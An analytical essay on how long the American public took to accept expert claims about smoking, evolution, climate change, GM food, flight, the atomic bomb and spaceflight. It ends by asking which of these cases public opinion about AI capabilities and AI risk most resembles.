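People had accepted a vaguer claim much earlier. In 1949, before the main studies, 60% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was harmful, though Gallup notes that answers to follow-up questions suggest they had milder harm in mind than people do now. People accepted the link to heart disease later than the link to cancer. In 1960, only 34% thought smoking was a cause of heart disease, compared with 60% in 1969.

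Behaviour changed later than belief. In Gallup's polls, 45% of Americans had smoked in the past week in 1954, and 43% had in 1972, nine years after a lasting majority accepted smoking's link to cancer. The share fell to 23% by 1999. Many smokers believed the warnings but couldn't stop, and in 1977, 66% of smokers said they would like to.

### Human evolution in the United States

Almost all biologists accepted evolution by 1880, but most Americans did not accept it until 2016, about 136 years later. University of Michigan's *Study* (2021) describes research by Jon Miller and colleagues using surveys that asked whether human beings had developed from earlier species of animals. Americans were evenly divided from 1985 until about 2010. Acceptance then rose from 40% to 54% in roughly a decade.

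This late rise was less than 17 points, so population turnover could explain nearly all of it. The researchers found that education, especially in science, was the strongest predictor of acceptance, and the share of Americans with a college degree almost doubled between 1988 and 2018. Religious fundamentalism was the strongest predictor of rejection. Among the most fundamentalist respondents, acceptance rose from 8% in 1988 to 32% in 2019, but most of the 2019 group can't have been among the adults surveyed in 1988.

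The lag was shorter in some other countries. In *Public Acceptance of Evolution*, Miller, Scott and Okamoto found that evolution was more widely accepted in Europe and Japan than in the United States, and they attributed the difference to American fundamentalism and the politicisation of science. All these countries had the same fossil evidence and much the same experts, so the quality of the evidence can't explain the difference.

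The date when most Americans accepted evolution also depends on the survey question. In 2014, two years before acceptance reached a majority in Miller's data, 65% of Americans agreed that humans had evolved over time, according to Pew Research Center's *Public and Scientists Express Strikingly Different Views about Science-Related Issues* (2015). Among members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, 98% agreed. But in a 2024 Gallup poll, 34% of Americans said God had guided human evolution and 24% said it had happened without God, as the National Center for Science Education's *Creationism at a new low, according to Gallup* reports. Most Americans still don't accept the account in most biology textbooks, in which nobody guides the process.

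Few people have a practical reason to decide whether humans evolved. A smoker who rejects the link between smoking and cancer may die as a result, but rejecting evolution does most people no harm, and accepting it may cause trouble with their family or church.

### Human-caused climate change

The United Nations' climate panel concluded in 2001 that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years. Most Americans already agreed by one measure, but by another they still didn't 25 years later.

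Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* reports whether people think rising temperatures are due more to human pollution or to natural changes. A majority of every political group chose pollution in 2001, and 64% of all adults did in March 2026. *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026) found that only 48% of respondents surveyed that same month said the Earth was warming mostly because of human activity. That figure has stayed between 45% and 53% since 2016.

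Most of the difference comes from the answers each poll offered. Kennedy and Pula also let people say there was no solid evidence of warming (12%) or that they weren't sure (17%). Among those who named a cause, 69% chose human activity, compared with 66% in Gallup's poll. Gallup didn't offer these options, and many people who would have chosen them apparently picked a cause instead. An analyst who wants to know whether the public has accepted the scientists' view must first decide whether to count people who doubt the evidence or aren't sure.

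The stable averages hide a large change within each party:

| Blame human pollution | 2001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 72% | 90% |
| Independents | 59% | 65% |
| Republicans | 52% | 28% |

Republicans became much less convinced during these 25 years, even as scientists became surer. The timing suggests that party leaders contributed to this. Anthony Leiserowitz of Yale told Axios (2018) that the share of Republicans who thought climate change was happening peaked in 2008, when their presidential candidate was John McCain, who championed climate action. Two years later, it had dropped by 14%. But a severe recession began in the same period, and people who had lost their jobs may have had less patience with warnings about the climate.

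Kennedy and Pula's results partly fit Zaller's prediction that well-informed supporters of opposing parties move apart. Democrats with more education were more likely to blame human activity, while education made no difference among Republicans. If education had only helped people understand the evidence, it should have made Republicans more convinced too.

Some Republicans may not know how widely scientists agree. In 2021, 87% of Democrats but only 44% of Republicans told Gallup that most scientists believed warming was occurring, according to the National Center for Science Education's *Political polarization on climate change continues, according to Gallup*. But people may also adjust what they think scientists believe to fit their own views.

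Experience of the weather has had a smaller effect. In 2012, 2016 and 2017, most Americans reported unusually warm winters, and in each of those years the share who worried a great deal about global warming was at least five percentage points higher than the year before. A mild winter is poor evidence of a warming planet because weather varies, but people can notice it for themselves.

### The safety of genetically modified food

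Scientists and the public disagree even more about GM food. In Pew's 2014 surveys, 88% of AAAS members said it was safe to eat, compared with 37% of the public. This 51-point gap was the largest of the 13 Pew reported. The gap was 37 points for climate change and 33 for evolution.

Public opinion then moved further from the scientists' view. Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans who thought GM food was worse for health than other food rose from 39% in 2016 to 49% in 2018. It was 51% by October 2019, when American shops had been selling GM food for a quarter of a century.

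Agri-Pulse (2015) reports that a majority of both Democrats and Republicans doubted that GM food was safe, with little difference between the parties, so party loyalty doesn't explain these doubts. Not having heard about GM food doesn't explain them either. Pew Research Center reports that in the 2019 survey, 55% of those who had heard a lot about GM food thought it was worse for health, compared with 39% of those who had heard nothing. People who are worried may pay more attention to the subject, or most of what people hear about it may be alarming.

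People also had little to gain by changing their minds. Most GM crops help farmers more than shoppers, and a worried shopper can usually buy something else. Eating GM food for years isn't convincing evidence of its safety either, because people who feel well can still wonder whether it will harm them later. It takes something like a vaccine trial or a national health study to answer that question.

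### The Wright brothers' five years

In the 1950s, it took a decade of reports to persuade Americans that smoking caused cancer. The inventors of powered flight spent nearly five years failing to get people to believe them, but almost everyone did within weeks once the public could see it.

Orville and Wilbur Wright first flew on 17 December 1903 at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina. Two months earlier, the astronomer Simon Newcomb had argued in an article that a flying machine wouldn't be practical. In 1904 and 1905 the brothers flew repeatedly over a field near Dayton, Ohio, beside a public road and a tram line. People who had seen the flights came to a local newspaper's office to ask why it hadn't reported them. Its city editor, Dan Kumler, later explained, "We just didn't believe it." Kelly (1955), in *They Wouldn't Believe The Wrights Had Flown*, thinks articles like Newcomb's influenced newspaper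 editors, and through them the public.

In January 1906, *Scientific American* was still sceptical. It argued that if such important experiments were happening, enterprising reporters would have published the story long ago (reprinted in *50, 100 & 150 Years Ago*, 2006). Kelly suspects that passengers on a railway near the field reasoned the same way and decided that the thing in the sky must be a balloon. These witnesses relied on the newspapers, the newspapers trusted the scientists, and a scientific magazine took the lack of newspaper coverage as evidence against the experiments. This resembles pluralistic ignorance, except that people were hiding an observation rather than an opinion.

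Anyone who checked could quickly find out that the Wright brothers had flown. In December 1905 Henry Weaver, an Ohio businessman, spent a day in Dayton at the request of a relative in the French Aero Club. He talked to a farmer and several neighbours who had seen the flights, and left completely convinced. His letter persuaded hardly any of the club's members. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Wright Brothers Bibliography*, *Scientific American* sent questions a few months later to 17 people whom the Wrights had named as witnesses. In April 1906 the magazine published *The Wright Aeroplane and Its Performances*, which accepted that the brothers had flown.

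Most people remained doubtful for another two years. The brothers didn't fly between late 1905 and the spring of 1908, so nobody could see the machine in the air. According to Smithsonian magazine's *I Have Today Seen Wilbur Wright and his Great White Bird*, they stopped because they feared rivals would steal their design. In May 1908 several reporters hid in the woods at Kitty Hawk and watched the machine carry two men. One sent an article about the flight to a leading magazine, and the editor replied that it didn't seem to qualify "either as fact or fiction".

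Wilbur flew in public in France that August, and Orville in September at Fort Myer, near Washington. By Kelly's account, widespread disbelief ended there. Fewer than a thousand people saw Orville first take off, so most Americans must have accepted the claim because of what they read. But they were now reading about flights that were open to the public and watched by army officers and photographers.

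Nobody polled the public in 1908. Kelly, the Wrights' authorised biographer, had reason to make the doubters look foolish, and his interviews took place decades after the events. The magazines and army letters of the time support his general account, but they are better evidence of what editors and officials thought than of what ordinary readers thought.

### The atomic bomb and the race to the moon

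We can learn little from the atomic bomb about how the public responds to experts, because the US government kept the project secret and hardly anyone had heard physicists' claim that a bomb could be built until one had been. Scientists tested the first bomb in July 1945, and President Truman announced the bombing of Hiroshima three weeks later, on 6 August. By the summer of 1946, 98% of Americans had heard of the bomb, according to a republished account of surveys from that year (Eberhart, 2020).

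Americans accepted that the atomic bomb existed, but few made it a priority. In October 1945, pollsters asked them to name the most important problem the country would face in the next year. Jobs came first, with 42%, and only 2% mentioned controlling the bomb. Meanwhile, many of the scientists who had built the bomb were warning that there would be an arms race without international control. The share of Americans who thought developing the bomb had been a good idea fell from 69% in September 1945 to 55% in a later Gallup poll, according to Time.

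Space travel is a better parallel for AI, because people had to judge a forecast. The historian Roger Launius has collected early polls about it. In 1949, only 15% of Americans thought people would reach the moon within 50 years, and 70% thought they wouldn't. Around the time the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, 41% thought it would take no more than 25 years, and 25% thought it would take longer. By December 1959, pollsters were asking which country would get there first, and 44% said the Soviet Union while 35% said the United States (Marist Poll's *Time Machine*). The question assumed that someone would succeed, but nearly eight in ten people were willing to name a country.

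Sputnik probably wasn't the only cause. Between 1952 and 1955, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun explained space travel to millions of Americans in *Collier's* magazine and on Disney's television programmes. This may be the best example of experts persuading the public to accept a technological forecast before it came true. But there is no poll from just before the launch, so nobody can separate von Braun's influence from Sputnik's. He could also point to real rockets, which had been flying higher every few years since the 1940s.

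### The lags compared

| Claim | When experts agreed | When most Americans agreed | Lag | What probably moved people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking causes lung cancer | 1957–1964 | 1963 | Six years at most | Repeated official reports |
| Humans evolved | About 1880 | 2016 | About 136 years | Education and generational change |
| People are causing climate change | 2001 | By 2001 (Gallup), or not by 2026 (Pew) | None, or over 25 years | Party leaders, in both directions |
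| GM food is safe | By 2014 | Not by 2019 | Over five years | Nothing so far |
| Aeroplanes can fly | 1906 | September 1908 | Over two years | Public flights |
| An atomic bomb works | July 1945 | August 1945 | Three weeks | Its use in war |
| People will reach the moon | No clear date | Between 1949 and 1959 | Unknown | Popular science and Sputnik |

These lags range from weeks to more than a century, and some haven't ended, so an average would be meaningless. The claims that spread fastest were about machines that any spectator could see working. Those that stalled were about slow or invisible processes, which most people could judge only by trusting someone else. The claim that smoking causes lung cancer falls in between, because nobody can see a cigarette cause a tumour, but many families had lost a smoker to the disease.

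Strong agreement among experts hasn't been enough to make the public follow quickly. Scientists agreed more about evolution than about GM food or the climate, yet the public has taken longest to accept evolution. General trust in scientists can't explain the pattern either, since the same people believed scientists about cigarettes and doubted them about GM food.

### Transformations that didn't arrive on time

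In March 1964, a committee of writers, academics and activists sent President Johnson a memorandum called "The Triple Revolution". Its signatories included the chemist Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who later won one. They argued that computers and self-regulating machines were creating a system that could produce almost without limit and would need less and less human labour. Because most people would no longer earn wages, they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income.

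American unemployment was then a little over 5%, and by 1969 it had fallen to 3.5%. A national commission on automation reported in 1966 that technology eliminated particular jobs but not work in general. The memorandum's supporters could reply that it set no exact date, and that the Vietnam War and tax cuts had kept people in work. Still, planning a career around jobs disappearing in the 1970s would have been a serious mistake.

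The committee was worried about machines that were already in use. Factories were automating, and banks and insurers were buying computers. People who saw this had good evidence that machines could replace some workers, but the forecast also depended on how many new jobs would appear, which nobody could tell from watching a factory automate. Specialists weren't reliable on the subject either. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person could.

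Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, went through a similar cycle. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted molecular "assemblers" that could build almost anything atom by atom, and warned that assemblers that copied themselves might consume the living world. In 2001, officials at the US National Science Foundation forecast that nanotechnology would be worth a trillion dollars a year by about 2015. Nanotechnology has since improved coatings, medicines and computer chips, but nobody has built a general-purpose assembler. The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that such a machine was impossible, so experts never agreed that Drexler's assemblers could be built.

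In 2007 Dietram Scheufele and colleagues compared a survey of 363 American nanotechnology researchers with a poll of the public. The researchers were more optimistic than the public about the benefits, but also more worried about some risks. About 30% of them worried about new health problems, compared with about 20% of the public, and 20% worried about pollution, compared with 15%. The public worried more than the researchers about losing jobs and privacy.

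The experts' health worries therefore hadn't spread to the public by 2007. Most Americans had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, so they couldn't share specialised worries about it. They applied to it the concerns they already had about new technology, much as people do when they tell pollsters that AI will take jobs.

Polls about the future show that the public can also expect too much without a campaign. In 1999, eight in ten Americans thought cancer would probably be cured within 50 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Optimism Reigns, Technology Plays Key Role*. In 1965, 48% expected a cure for the common cold within 20 years. In 1989, after that deadline had passed, 23% expected one by 2000. The later question allowed less time, but the drop fits the idea that people lose faith in a forecast when its date passes.

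### The cases people remember

The famous cases of public doubt, like those of scientific doubt, are a biased sample that makes experts look better and the public slower than they really are. Suppose eminent people make 100 startling forecasts, the public doubts all of them, and 20 come true. A writer who collects the famous cases will find the 20 in which the public should have listened sooner and miss the 80 in which it was right to doubt.

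The table of lags has this bias, because every claim in it is either true or, in the case of GM food, supported by nearly all the relevant scientists. Calling the delay a "lag" assumes that the public should eventually agree with the experts. But the public was right not to accept the 1964 committee's claim that most work was about to disappear.

A second bias, in the opposite direction, makes lags look short. Analysts can calculate a lag only after the public has accepted a claim. If the public accepts one claim after five years and still rejects another after 30, the average completed lag is five years, but analysts can't use that average to predict how long the next claim will take.

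Forecasts recorded in advance avoid the first bias. In 1998 Gallup asked Americans what would happen by 2025, and WTOP's *Americans in 1998 tried to predict 2025. Here's what they got right* (2025) checked some of the answers. Most people correctly expected a Black president, a deadly new disease and that gay marriage would be common. They also correctly doubted that space travel would be common or that aliens would make contact. They wrongly expected a woman president, a cure for cancer and that people would routinely live to 100. Axios' *Prognosticating in 1999* (2026) found a similar mix of right and wrong predictions in a Pew survey, where 64% had correctly expected a terrorist attack on the United States.

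The majority was right about five of WTOP's eight examples, but neither of the medical breakthroughs it expected happened. Eight forecasts are too few to estimate a success rate, and journalists chose them from a longer list. They do show that the public isn't always sceptical of forecasts about technology, although the Wright brothers' case alone might suggest that it is.

### Which cases AI resembles

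AI fits several of these groups because people make different claims about it. The claim that AI can do impressive things is closest to powered flight. Anyone can try a chatbot, and Pew's measure of concern rose by 14 points in the months after ChatGPT appeared. But a chatbot's success is harder to judge. Spectators at Fort Myer could see that the aeroplane was in the air, whereas a user who gets a plausible legal answer may not know whether it is right. The user may also be using a free model much weaker than the best ones. This could be why fewer than half of Americans told YouGov in April 2026 that AI was better than professionals at any of the abilities it asked about.

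The mathematicians who saw AI solve problems in their own fields in October 2026 were in a position closer to that of the spectators who watched Orville Wright fly at Fort Myer in 1908. Most other people had to take the mathematicians' word for it, as newspaper readers in 1908 took the word of reporters.

The claim that AI will transform society is still a forecast, like the claims of 1964. People could see working machines then too, and eminent signatories inferred from them that the whole economy would change. But a computer in 1964 did a few fixed tasks, while current models write software, prove theorems and answer questions on almost any subject, so the failure of the earlier forecast is weak evidence against the present one. It does show that people can't tell from using a technology every day what it will do to the economy in 20 years.

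Accepting a forecast in a poll may also change very little. In 2010, 81% of Americans expected computers to hold conversations like humans by 2050 (Pew Research Center's *Public Sees a Future Full of Promise and Peril*). ChatGPT still surprised many people when it arrived 12 years later, presumably including some who had said they expected computers to converse like humans.

Years of safe use can't rule out the harms people fear from GM food, or the possibility that AI could cause extinction, especially if the danger would come from AI systems that don't exist yet. But scientists largely agree that GM food is safe, while AI researchers have no settled view on extinction for the public to accept or reject.

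Commercial interests also differ from those in the tobacco case. Cigarette companies gained when people doubted the scientists. AI companies gain when investors and customers believe their products are powerful, but may lose if voters become frightened enough to demand strict laws. Some AI company leaders have nevertheless warned of the dangers themselves, and much of the doubt comes from independent researchers with no commercial stake.

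Opinion on AI risk has started to split along political lines, as opinion on climate change did. In YouGov's polls on whether AI would end humanity, conservatives were three points more worried than liberals in 2023, but 17 points less worried by September 2026. That 20-point swing took about three years, while the gap between Democrats and Republicans on Gallup's climate question took 25 years to widen by 42 points. The comparison is loose, since YouGov's figures divide people by ideology and Gallup's by party. Republicans moved away from the scientists' view on climate change, whereas conservatives' worry about AI has stayed almost level. If conservatives start to follow President Trump, who called the fear of extinction a hoax, their worry could fall while liberals' rises, and the national average might barely move.
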